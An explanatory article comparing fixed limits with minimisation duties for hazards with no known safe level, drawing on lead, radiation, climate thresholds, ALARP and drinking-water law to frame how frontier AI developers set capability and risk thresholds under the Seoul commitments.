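# Limits or minimisation for dangerous AI capabilities with no known safe level

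## What are threshold limits and minimisation goals?

Threshold limits and minimisation goals are two kinds of rule for controlling hazards. A threshold limit, or limit, is a fixed level that nobody may exceed, and anyone who stays below it has fully met the rule. A minimisation goal is an aim or duty to keep reducing a hazard or risk, with no level at which the effort may automatically stop. Safety regulators have long had to choose between the two, or combine them, for hazards with no known safe level, such as ionising radiation and lead. Nobody has shown that any exposure to these hazards above zero is harmless. Companies and governments now face a similar choice over the most advanced AI systems, which may be able to do things that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

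### Hazard, risk and the two rules

Safety regulators distinguish between hazard and risk, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm" in its *Risk Lexicon* (2021); risk depends on both the level of the hazard and how likely it is to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, likewise defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Risk can therefore change while the hazard stays the same. For example, a barrier that keeps people out of a dangerous area reduces the risk but leaves the hazard in place, as Ireland's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Authority (HSA), explains in *Hazard and Risk*.

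Suppose a factory releases a toxic gas. The gas is the hazard, and the risk is the chance that the neighbours fall ill and how ill they would be. The operator fits a filter to the chimney, which is a safeguard, and the risk that remains is the residual risk. With the filter running, the factory emits 9 units a day, and the legal limit is 10.

Under that limit, the operator complies if she emits 9 units every year, or 9.9 if business picks up, and she has no duty to go lower. A minimisation goal would require her to look for a way to get from 9 units down to 8, and then to look for further reductions. She may eventually run out of sensible measures, but she has to show that she has, and she has to look again if a better filter comes on the market.

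The choice of rule also changes who is at fault. A factory that emits 11 units breaks the limit, however hard its operator tried. Under a minimisation goal with no limit attached, a factory that emits 50 units complies if its operator has taken every measure a regulator could fairly expect, while a factory that emits 3 units is at fault if its operator ignored a cheap way to reach 2. An inspector can check a limit by reading a meter, but to check a minimisation goal he has to know what the operator could have done but didn't.

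Triggers and red lines are easy to mistake for limits. A trigger is a threshold that creates a duty to act when crossed but does not forbid the activity from continuing. If the operator had to notify the regulator at 7 units, her factory would have crossed the trigger but would still be within the limit. A red line is a prohibition that applies whatever safeguards are in place, such as a ban on that particular gas even with a filter.

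If the gas has no known safe level, a limit of 10 units reflects how much risk a society has decided to accept in return for what the factory makes. It does not mean that 9 units is safe. OPSS calls this tolerability, the acceptability of a perceived risk given society's current values. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a study of what AI companies could borrow from other industries, cites the figures of the British nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries also set a minimisation goal beneath an upper limit, usually ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which operators reduce risk until the money and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

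### Form and force

A rule can take the form of a limit or a minimisation goal. Its force is voluntary if those who follow it have only promised to, and binding if it is legally enforceable. Either form can have either force, which gives four combinations.

| | Voluntary | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | AI companies pledge not to deploy a model whose risk they cannot keep below a threshold | The law caps the factory's emissions at 10 units |
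| **Minimisation goal** | The factory's owner promises to emit less every year | Employers must protect people as far as is "reasonably practicable" |

The voluntary limit in the table comes from a pledge that companies made in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text. The binding minimisation goal comes from ordinary British safety law. *Identify the risks and hazards*, guidance for businesses from Bassetlaw District Council, an English local authority, says the law requires reasonably practicable protection but not the elimination of all risk. Koessler and colleagues trace this principle, which is legally binding even though it sets no numerical limit, to the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

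Debates that set "voluntary reduction" against "fixed limits" often confuse a target's form (limit or minimisation goal) with its force (legally binding or voluntary). Suppose firms under a legal limit cut their pollution more than firms that had only promised to do their best. This would not show that limits work better than minimisation goals, because only the firms under the limit faced inspectors and fines, which might explain the whole difference. A fair test of form would compare a legal limit with a legal duty to minimise, or a pledge to stay under some number with a pledge to keep reducing. The confusion also leads people to overlook compulsory reduction, because they think of reduction as voluntary by nature.

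### Frontier AI and its thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI of its time. The Seoul text applies the term to general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Koessler and colleagues point out that an earlier version of this definition referred to "today's" most advanced models, and that dropping the word allows the frontier to move. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, without a fixed figure for model size or training computation. It adds that the boundary shifts with a model's tools, permissions and operating environment, so the same model can do more if somebody connects it to better tools.

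A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could contribute to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. In the factory example, the capability corresponds to the gas, not the illness. Safety engineers would call the capability a hazard, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies their methods to frontier AI, describes approaches to hazard analysis that focus on capabilities. The same paper says it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should identify. Engineers at a chemical plant can usually list the ways a tank might fail, but a similar list for a general-purpose model has no obvious end.

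Developers and regulators use three kinds of threshold for such systems. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. For example, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards or a halt is needed. A risk threshold is a stated likelihood and severity of harm above which risk is unacceptable. American aviation, for example, uses a threshold of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

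Computation is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of harm. Risk is what matters, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Capability is a better indicator of harm than computation and easier to estimate than risk, which is why Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help decide where to set them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that capability thresholds have become the most common type in companies' safety policies.

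When a company uses the word "threshold", it may mean a limit or a trigger. Bengio and colleagues include both in their definition of a risk threshold, which separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and sets off particular actions when a model exceeds it. In the policies they compare, a "high" rating at Meta was a limit, because the company would not release the model, at least until safeguards brought the rating down. At Microsoft, the same rating triggered further review and more safeguards.

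### What there is to reduce

A minimisation goal for AI has to specify what the developer is to reduce, and there are at least three candidates.

The most direct target is the capability itself. A developer might leave certain biology papers out of the training data, or decide not to train a model further in that field. But many dangerous capabilities are also useful. Koessler and colleagues describe a model that helps scientists develop new medicines and might also help terrorists develop new toxins. A developer who removes that capability loses the help with medicines too.

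A developer could instead reduce access, which is the AI counterpart of the barrier around the dangerous area. The model keeps the capability, but fewer people can use it. Bengio and colleagues list the usual means: customer identity checks, staged release to small groups, and access through a controlled online service, so that the developer can still intervene if something goes wrong. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* argues that existing company and government thresholds mostly concern what developers must do as capability rises, rather than who may obtain the capability afterwards.

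The broadest candidate is residual risk, the risk that remains once all safeguards are in place. Reducing capability or access will often lower it, as will filters that block dangerous requests and security that prevents theft of the model. Measures unrelated to the model will often lower it too. Bengio and colleagues give the example of companies that sell synthetic DNA screening their orders for dangerous sequences. The drawback is that the developer only partly controls residual risk. It also depends on how many malicious people there are, how competent they are and how well society has prepared, so it can rise even if the model doesn't change.

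Capability, access and residual risk can move in different directions. If a company replaces its model with one that is far more capable in biology, but offers the new model only to laboratories it has vetted, capability rises while access falls. Whether residual risk rises or falls depends on how good the vetting is and how well the company guards the model from theft. If neither the company nor a critic specifies which quantity is to be minimised, the company could truthfully claim to be minimising and the critic could truthfully deny it.

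The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Researchers often measure uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm, by comparing people who have the system with people who have only the internet. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies instead state how much risk they will accept in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If each company's release becomes part of the next company's baseline, total risk can keep growing even though each release adds only a little.

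### The Seoul commitments

The question of limits for AI took its present form at a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More had joined by February 2025 (UK government, 2024). Each signatory promised to publish a policy, now called a frontier safety framework, on severe risks from its most capable models.

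The companies' central promise was to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close their models came to them. They would set these thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. They would continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged that its residual risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard could keep it there, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could define the thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, so long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them.

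This is a limit on residual risk, and it is voluntary, as the text states. Companies also promise to keep investing in their ability to assess risk and to look for additional safeguards, but only "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". A company whose residual risk is already below its threshold, and likely to stay there, has therefore not promised to reduce it further.

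The text also doesn't contain a number. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, took up the Seoul wording and found no common definition or scale for deciding what counts as intolerable. They recommended margins of safety and "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than waiting for better data. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still treated the acceptable level of risk as an open question, and reported that there was no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

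Some of this difficulty may pass with time. The OECD's post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* (2025) summarises a discussion at the 2025 Paris summit between AI developers and experts from aviation and nuclear power. Participants observed that AI systems keep changing, serve many purposes and have a short record of accidents, which makes their risk hard to quantify. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. Participants also accepted that "how safe is safe enough?" is partly a question of values, so better data would not fully settle it.

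A developer whose model falls just under the developer's threshold is like the factory that emits 9 units under a limit of 10, except that the developer set the limit itself. If nobody knows what level is safe, should the developer be free to stop there, have to keep reducing the danger, or face both a limit and a duty to go further below it?

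## What does it mean that no safe level is known?

Whether anyone should be free to stop at a limit depends partly on why no safe level is known. Scientists use the phrase in at least four situations:

- Researchers find harm at every level they can study, and have reason to think it continues down to zero. Lead in children's blood is an example.
- Any harm at low levels is too small to detect among illnesses with other causes. This is the position with cancer and low doses of ionising radiation.
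- A safe level exists, but nobody knows where it ends. Some amount of warming would probably make the Greenland ice sheet melt much faster, but nobody knows how much.
- Each person has a safe level, but it differs from one person to the next. The dose of radiation that injures skin or other tissue is like this.

A small further reduction has a different effect in each case. Less lead probably helps every child a little. Less radiation may spare a few people, whom nobody can identify, or no one. Slightly less warming matters greatly to the ice sheet if it keeps the temperature below the critical point, and very little otherwise. Where people's thresholds differ, a small reduction protects only those whose exposure it brings below their threshold.

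### Lead and the "level of concern"

For decades the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set a level of lead in children's blood above which doctors and health departments should act. It lowered that level from 60 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) in 1960 to 25 by 1990. In 1991, 10 µg/dL became the "level of concern". The CDC's Advisory Committee on Childhood Lead Poisoning Prevention recounted this history in *Low Level Lead Exposure Harms Children* (2012) and recommended abolishing the term.

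In 2005 the CDC had looked at evidence of harm below 10 and kept the number. The IQ data at those levels came from fewer than 200 children. Poor housing, poverty and lead exposure also tend to occur together in the US, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of lead. Laboratories could not measure such low levels precisely, and doctors had no reliable way to lower a child's level if it was already under 10.

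By 2012 researchers had studied many more children. The committee cited an estimate that a rise from 1 to 4 µg/dL is associated with a loss of 2.3 to 5.2 IQ points, with 3.7 as the best guess. Poverty did not seem to explain the pattern. Researchers found it among well-off families in Boston, and in the smelter town of Mitrovica, where homes and mothers' IQ scores compared favourably with those in less polluted Pristina. In a study of 780 children, IQ at age seven tracked the child's current lead level and not the level at age two, which counts against the objection that a low level at school age might merely be the remnant of a much higher one in infancy.

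Lead accounted for only 1 to 4 per cent of the variation in children's cognitive ability. Even so, a small shift in the average greatly changes how many children have extreme scores. On a standard IQ scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3 per cent of children score below 70. If the mean falls by four points, that share rises to about 4.2 per cent.

The committee recommended dropping the level of concern because nobody could identify a lead level without harmful effects, and the effects seemed irreversible. Another reason was that people had come to read the number as the point at which lead becomes toxic to an individual child, when the CDC had meant it to guide action across a population. Christopher Portier, who directed the CDC's environmental health centre, called the term "a misleading statement", according to Science News' *Redefining ‘concern’ over lead*.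 The CDC accepted the committee's recommendations in 2012.

The IQ estimate extends down only to 1 µg/dL, so the claim that harm continues to zero is a short extrapolation. According to a review the committee quoted, other factors also distort the estimated slope to an unknown degree.

The CDC now uses a reference value instead of a level of concern. The reference value is the blood lead level that 97.5 per cent of American children aged one to five fall below. It was 5 µg/dL in 2012 and has been 3.5 since October 2021. A child above it gets follow-up tests and a search for the source of the lead, but the CDC describes it as "not a health-based standard or a toxicity threshold". Because the CDC calculates it from children's blood levels, it falls as exposure falls, and some children are above it at every update. It would also stop falling if exposure stopped falling, however much harm remained.

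### Dose-response curves

A dose-response relation describes how the probability or amount of harm changes with the level of exposure. Much of the argument about safe levels concerns the shape of this relation at low doses, where evidence is thinnest. Under a threshold curve, exposure does no harm up to a certain dose, and harm rises from there. Under a linear no-threshold curve, harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, so halving the dose halves the harm. An S-shaped curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off once the exposure has harmed nearly everyone it can.

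Dose-response curves that agree at high doses can give very different predictions at low ones. For example, a chemical might make 100 in every 10,000 people ill at a dose of 100 units, with no data at lower doses. Three curves that all fit this observation give different predictions at 10 units. A linear curve predicts 10 illnesses per 10,000 people, an S-shaped curve whose lower part rises with the square of the dose predicts 1, and a curve with a threshold at 20 units predicts none.

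Some studies of lead found that each extra microgram did more harm at low levels than at high ones. If that is right, extrapolating in a straight line from heavily exposed children would understate the harm to lightly exposed ones. The CDC warned in 2005 that other factors might produce this pattern artificially, and the Advisory Committee on Childhood Lead Poisoning Prevention thought the exact shape of the curve had no bearing on whether lead does harm below 10 micrograms per decilitre.

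The choice between a limit and a minimisation goal depends heavily on how harm rises with exposure. If the relationship is linear, removing one unit of exposure prevents the same amount of harm whether exposure starts at 100 units or at 5, so there is no natural place to stop. If there is a known threshold below which exposure causes no harm, a limit set at that threshold achieves everything a minimisation goal could.

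An S-shaped curve can arise even when every individual has a sharp threshold. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie most national radiation rules, explained in 2007 that tissue injury appears only after radiation has killed or disabled enough of a tissue's cells. That gives each person a threshold, but thresholds differ between people, so no single dose separates safe from unsafe for a whole group. If 1,000 people have thresholds that follow a bell curve centred on 100 units with a standard deviation of 20, a dose of 60 units injures about 23 of them, 80 units injures about 159, and 100 units injures half.

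The ICRP's published thresholds for tissue injury are therefore the doses at which about 1 per cent of people suffer the injury. In the example, that dose would be about 53 units and would injure ten people. A limit can still work well for this kind of injury, because a regulator can set it low enough to protect even sensitive people. The ICRP judges that doses up to about 100 milligray do not impair any tissue's function to a clinically relevant degree, and that its existing dose limits prevent such injuries.

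### Radiation and the missing five deaths

Radiation can cause cancer without disabling a whole tissue. The ICRP points to evidence that DNA damage in single cells, and the errors cells make in repairing it, are central to the process. Even a small dose therefore plausibly carries a small risk, so the ICRP assumes that, below about 100 millisieverts (mSv), the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose. A sievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological effect. For comparison, the average person in the UK receives 2.3 mSv a year from natural background radiation, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxford review*.

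The ICRP puts the overall risk of death at about 5 per cent per sievert. Its more detailed figure for cancer, 5.5 per cent, weights each cancer by how often it kills and how much it damages a patient's life. Both figures come largely from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, who received their dose all at once. ICRP's *Task Group 91* describes how the commission adjusts for this by assuming that low doses do less harm per unit and dividing the risk by 2. A committee of the US National Academies preferred to divide by 1.5, which would raise the estimate by up to a third.

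Now suppose that 100,000 people each receive 1 mSv, a thousandth of a sievert. At 5 per cent per sievert, each person's extra risk of fatal cancer is 1 in 20,000, so the linear model implies 5 extra deaths. If one in five of these people would die of cancer anyway, the expected number of deaths without the radiation is 20,000, and chance alone would make the actual number vary with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 126. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard deviations, here some 250 deaths, before they take a difference seriously. Five deaths is about 4 per cent of one standard deviation.

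A larger study would help, but the number of people needed soon becomes impossibly large. The table shows how many people researchers would have to follow for the extra deaths to reach two standard deviations, under the same assumptions.

| Dose to each person | Extra risk of fatal cancer if harm is linear | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mSv | 0.5% | 25,600 |
| 10 mSv | 0.05% | 2.56 million |
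| 1 mSv | 0.005% | 256 million |

Detecting the effect of a tenth of the dose takes a hundred times as many people. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that researchers know exactly how many people would have died without the radiation. In practice they need a comparison group, and a tiny difference in smoking between the two groups could hide the whole effect or be mistaken for it.

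So a study that finds no extra cancers at 1 mSv has not shown that 1 mSv is safe. The figure of five deaths depends on the assumption that the curve is straight, and the ICRP says that evidence to confirm this beyond doubt is unlikely ever to appear. It also advises public health planners not to calculate hypothetical deaths from very small doses to very large numbers of people. The example shows how much harm could escape detection, but it is not a forecast.

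The biological evidence is inconclusive. Cells may adapt to low doses in ways that protect them, which would mean the linear model overestimates the risk. Damaged cells may also affect their neighbours, which could mean the model underestimates it. The ICRP considered both effects and found them too poorly understood to build into its model. In a 2005 report, the French Academies argued that there is a practical threshold for radiation-induced cancer.

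### A threshold in an unknown place

The Greenland ice sheet poses a different problem, because the danger there may begin at a definite point. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) opens with this example. Liski and Salanié expect melting to speed up dramatically once the temperature rises past some point, but nobody knows whether the world passed that point in the 1970s or has yet to reach it.

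In a simple model, a catastrophe that causes a loss D begins at a threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Anyone who goes straight to level x has an x in 100 chance of crossing the threshold, so the expected loss is D × x/100, which rises in a straight line from zero. Before anyone has taken a step, the expected loss from a single threshold in an unknown place is therefore the same as if harm rose steadily with every unit.

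The two cases are alike only on average. If harm is linear and 100,000 people receive 1 mSv each, roughly five die. With an unknown threshold, someone who moves to level 5 has a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing all of D. The expected loss also follows a straight line only if people believe that every position of the threshold is equally likely. If they thought the threshold was probably near the middle, the expected loss would follow an S-shaped curve, for the same mathematical reason as in the tissue injury example. That curve counted the people whose thresholds lay below the dose, and this one gives the probability that the single threshold lies below the level reached.

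Each safe step makes the next one more dangerous, because fewer places are left where the threshold could be. Once someone has reached level x safely, the threshold must lie in the remaining 100 − x units, and the chance that it lies in the next one is 1/(100 − x). That chance is 1 per cent at the start, 2 per cent at 50, 5 per cent at 80 and 10 per cent at 90.

If each unit brings a benefit b, that step is worth taking as long as b is greater than D/(100 − x), so the stopping point is x = 100 − D/b. If the harm from the catastrophe is 40 times the benefit of one unit, the stopping point is 60. If the harm is more than 100 times the benefit, even the first step is a mistake.

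This argument supports a ceiling at the level already reached, or not far above it. It gives no reason to go lower, because every level reached so far has turned out to be safe and going back would give up benefits without improving safety. In this situation, a limit works better than a minimisation goal.

Economists have studied versions of this problem since at least 1976, when Kemp asked how fast to eat a cake of unknown size. In the usual set-up, as Liski and Salanié describe it, the planner knows at once whether a step has crossed the threshold, and after each safe step she rules out a threshold at any lower level. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) applied the idea to climate policy, with a policymaker who learns about the threshold by watching how the climate responds. In its simulations, the possibility of tipping lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

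The rising odds, however, depend on the assumption that the threshold lies below 100. If it could instead be arbitrarily far away, and the chance of meeting it in the next unit were always the same, then after eighty safe steps the eighty-first would be as risky as the first. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) treats this as a special case of its model. Since nobody has direct evidence of where the threshold lies, the safe steps alone cannot show which pattern applies.

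### When the harm comes late

The simple model's more serious weakness is that it assumes instant feedback. An ice sheet can begin to collapse decades before the collapse becomes apparent. Someone who has reached level 50 without a disaster may already have crossed the threshold.

Suppose a planner jumps from 0 to 50 in a single year, and a catastrophe, once triggered, has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in each later year. Right after the jump, the chance that she has triggered it is 50 per cent. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance falls to about 26 per cent, and after thirty to about 4 per cent. Guillouet and Martimort make the same point by comparing two paths to the same level. Survival is good evidence that the threshold is above the current level if the rise happened long ago and the level has hardly changed since, but it is almost no evidence if most of the rise was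 recent.

When harm is delayed, going back can make sense. Liski and Salanié use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that earlier steps have already triggered the catastrophe. In their model, a retreat can't undo the trigger, but it may reduce the damage. For instance, if too many infections could make a health system collapse, a lockdown means fewer patients when the collapse comes. It also gives the planner time to see whether earlier infections have triggered a collapse. The best policy in such a case is to reduce infections first and then, if nothing happens and the planner grows more confident, let them rise again to the level before the lockdown or even higher.

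The opposite conclusion follows when retreating would do little to soften the catastrophe. A planner who thinks the catastrophe is probably already on its way then has little reason to hold back, and does better to enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In their analysis, the planner has a reason to retreat only if the level she would choose knowing that the catastrophe was coming is lower than the level at which she would stop if feedback were instant. Guillouet and Martimort find a similar change. Their planner raises her activity again near the highest possible position of the threshold, where she is almost sure that she has passed it.

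These results are theoretical, and neither paper estimates where a real threshold lies. The fatalistic result also depends heavily on the planner being right that it's too late. If she is wrong, she gives up her protection while it could still work. Still, the models undermine a common argument for staying at the current level, which is that nothing has gone wrong so far. The absence of harm is stronger evidence of safety the longer ago the last increase was and the faster harm would appear.

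### Assessing a risk and deciding what is acceptable

None of these calculations determines how much risk people should accept. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes how American regulators, after a long period of confusion, learned to separate estimating a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. In 1958 a US law known as the Delaney Clause banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Over the next two decades, laboratories learned to detect chemicals at parts per million and then parts per billion, and scientists began to suspect harm from doses they had thought safe. Federal agencies reached wildly different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses, and both industry and public interest groups sued.

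Congress and the Food and Drug Administration asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. Its research arm, the National Research Council, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* in 1983, now usually called the Red Book. The report distinguished risk assessment, which is working out what the harm is and how sure anyone can be about it, from risk management, which is deciding what to do about it. When agencies mix the two, scientists may shape an assessment to suit a policy, and officials may present a policy as if it followed from the science alone.

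The Red Book divided risk assessment into four steps. For lead, hazard identification establishes that the metal can damage a child's brain. Dose-response analysis estimates how many IQ points are lost at each blood lead level. Exposure assessment estimates how many children have each level. Risk characterisation combines these into an estimate of the total harm and its uncertainty. Deciding whether to spend the money to deal with lead paint, which is in about a third of American homes, is then a matter of risk management.

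Science and policy are hardest to separate at the dose-response step. When there are no data at low doses, an assessor has to choose a default curve, which is partly a policy decision. If the assessor uses a linear model but there is a threshold, society spends money to prevent deaths that would never have happened, and may give up useful things such as medical scans or nuclear power. If the assessor assumes a threshold but harm is linear, some people die of cancers that nobody can trace to the radiation. Scientists can say how plausible each curve is, but they cannot say as scientists which mistake is worse. The ICRP acknowledges something like this when it calls the linear model a "prudent basis" for practical protection, since prudence is a reason to act on a curve, not evidence that it is correct.

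This gives anyone with a stake in the outcome a reason to fight over the default. Companies that would benefit from looser radiation rules have long argued for threshold models, and in 2025 a presidential order told the US nuclear regulator to reconsider the linear model. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader distrusted risk assessment altogether. He thought it moved a political fight into technical language, and that the search for ever more precise numbers could become a permanent excuse for delay. The Red Book's partial answer was that agencies should state their assumptions openly, so that people can at least see what they disagree about.

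In 2005 the CDC kept its level of concern for lead in children's blood at 10 micrograms per deciliter, partly because doctors had no reliable treatment for children below that level. That was a sensible reason not to tell doctors to treat those children, but it had no bearing on whether lead was hurting them. Parents who saw only the number could easily take it as a finding about safety. In 2012 the Advisory Committee on Childhood Lead Poisoning Prevention made the distinction explicit by saying that the choice of a level for action depends mainly on whether effective remedies exist and whether there is money to pay for them.

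## How are radiation, polluted air and contaminated water regulated without a known safe level?

Regulators who cannot find a safe level still have to set rules for power stations, water companies and national governments. In most of the cases below, they have set a limit and added some pressure to go below it. The cases differ in who has to reduce the hazard and how they know when they have reduced it enough.

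### Radiation: dose limits and ALARA

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits radiation doses to 50 millisieverts (mSv) a year for workers at the sites it licenses and 1 mSv a year for members of the public. For about fifty years it has also required operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below those limits.

The limits alone would permit considerable risk. At the ICRP's estimate of 5 per cent per sievert, a worker who receives the full 50 mSv in a year has a 1 in 400 chance of eventually dying of cancer from that dose. Receiving it every year over a forty-year career raises the chance to about 1 in 10. The ICRP later lowered its recommended limit for workers to an average of 20 mSv a year, but the NRC declined to adopt it. The public limit of 1 mSv a year is much stricter. By the NRC's estimate, receiving that dose every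 year for 70 years would add 0.35 percentage points to an American's existing 20 per cent chance of dying of cancer.

Doses near licensed sites have been far below the public limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drew on studies of air emissions from 412 facilities and found that most exposed their neighbours to no more than 0.01 mSv a year. None exceeded 0.1 mSv, a tenth of the limit. ALARA may be a large part of the reason, but its effect can't be isolated from these figures because operators also have commercial reasons to keep radiation down.

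To apply ALARA, an operator needs to know what counts as reasonable, and the NRC has set a dollar value on avoided dose. It multiplies what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death by the risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose, which gives $5,200 for each person-rem avoided, in 2014 dollars. A rem is 10 mSv, so sparing one person 1 mSv, or ten people 0.1 mSv each, is worth $520. At a fatal cancer risk of 5 per cent per sievert, this implies a value of about $10.4 million per life.

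Suppose a shield at a plant would spare each of 20 workers 4 mSv. The total dose avoided would be 80 person-mSv, which is valued at $41,600. The plant should buy the shield if it costs $30,000. If it costs $60,000, the plant has a good reason not to, as long as everyone stays under the dose limit.

The NRC reports that, in practice, operators differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given radiation dose, and that their spending benchmarks are generally well above its own.

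### ALARP and gross disproportion

British law weights the same calculation towards safety. Under ALARP, an employer may decline to take a safety measure only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit, so the employer must still take a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth.

The test of what is "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner named Edwards, who was killed when an unsupported stretch of underground road gave way. The court considered whether the National Coal Board should have shored it up. Lord Justice Asquith said the employer had to show that the money, time and trouble of averting the risk were grossly disproportionate to the risk itself. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 kept the burden of proof on the employer, who must show a criminal court that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

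Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three regions, which it set out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001):

| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between those figures and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
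| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep existing precautions in place; the HSE does not usually press for more |

These figures are guidelines, and the legal duty still applies in the lowest region. In practice, though, the table combines the goal of minimisation with an upper limit and a lower point at which the regulator stops pressing for further reductions.

For a single safety measure, the employer's test is

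C > D × B

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the value of the harm it should prevent, and D is the disproportion factor. If the inequality holds, the employer may leave the measure out.

The HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. The plant will run for another 25 years, so its chance of exploding in that time is about 1 in 4,000. Multiplying that chance by the value of preventing each kind of injury gives the benefit of eliminating the danger.

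| Injuries in an explosion | Value of preventing each | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| 40 permanent injuries | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| 100 serious injuries | £20,500 | £512 |
| 200 slight injuries | £300 | £15 |
| **Total** | | **£9,283** |

The HSE thought a disproportion factor above 10 was unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. The sum is this small, even with 20 lives at stake, because the explosion will probably never happen. It depends almost entirely on the estimated chance of 1 in 100,000. If the true chance were ten times higher, the company might have to spend £930,000, so an employer who wants to avoid the expense has a motive to produce a low estimate.

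No law fixes the value of D. The figures used at the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station were up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Most employers never do this calculation. Inspectors usually compare a site with recognised good practice in its industry, and reserve detailed calculations for unusual or very serious hazards. Comparing sites with good practice makes ALARP easier to enforce, but it works best in industries old enough to have agreed on what good practice is.

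The European Commission thought the British approach too lenient and took the UK to court. It argued that EU law made employers responsible for their workers' safety without any "reasonably practicable" qualification. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007, because the Commission had not shown that the qualification broke EU law.

### Drinking water: a goal of zero and a feasible limit

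American drinking water law also pairs a limit with a lower aim, but the regulator makes most of the decisions about how far to reduce contamination. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the EPA sets an unenforceable health goal and an enforceable limit for a contaminant. The goal is the level at which no known or anticipated harm occurs, with a margin of safety. The EPA normally sets it at zero for a substance that probably causes cancer and has no known threshold. The limit must be as close to the goal as is feasible, given the available treatment technology and its cost.

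PFOA is one of the "forever chemicals" that manufacturers used in products such as non-stick coatings. In April 2024 the EPA set a health goal of zero for PFOA in drinking water and a limit of 4 parts per trillion, roughly the lowest concentration that laboratories across the country can measure reliably. A company whose water contains 3.9 parts per trillion complies with the limit, but it must print the goal beside the limit in its annual report to customers.

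The goal mainly affects future limits. The EPA must review each limit at least every six years, and the Act requires any revision to protect health at least as well as the old limit did. When treatment gets cheaper or laboratories can measure smaller amounts, the feasible level falls, and the EPA has grounds to lower the limit. A water company always has a fixed number to meet, which makes planning and inspection easier. The drawback is that reductions have to wait for the regulator, which may be slow, short of money or under political pressure.

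The PFOA limit has come under such pressure. Water utility associations challenged it in court in 2024. In May 2025 the EPA said it would keep the limits for PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, but planned to give utilities until 2031, instead of 2029, to comply. It also said it would withdraw the limits it had set for several other forever chemicals in the same rule.

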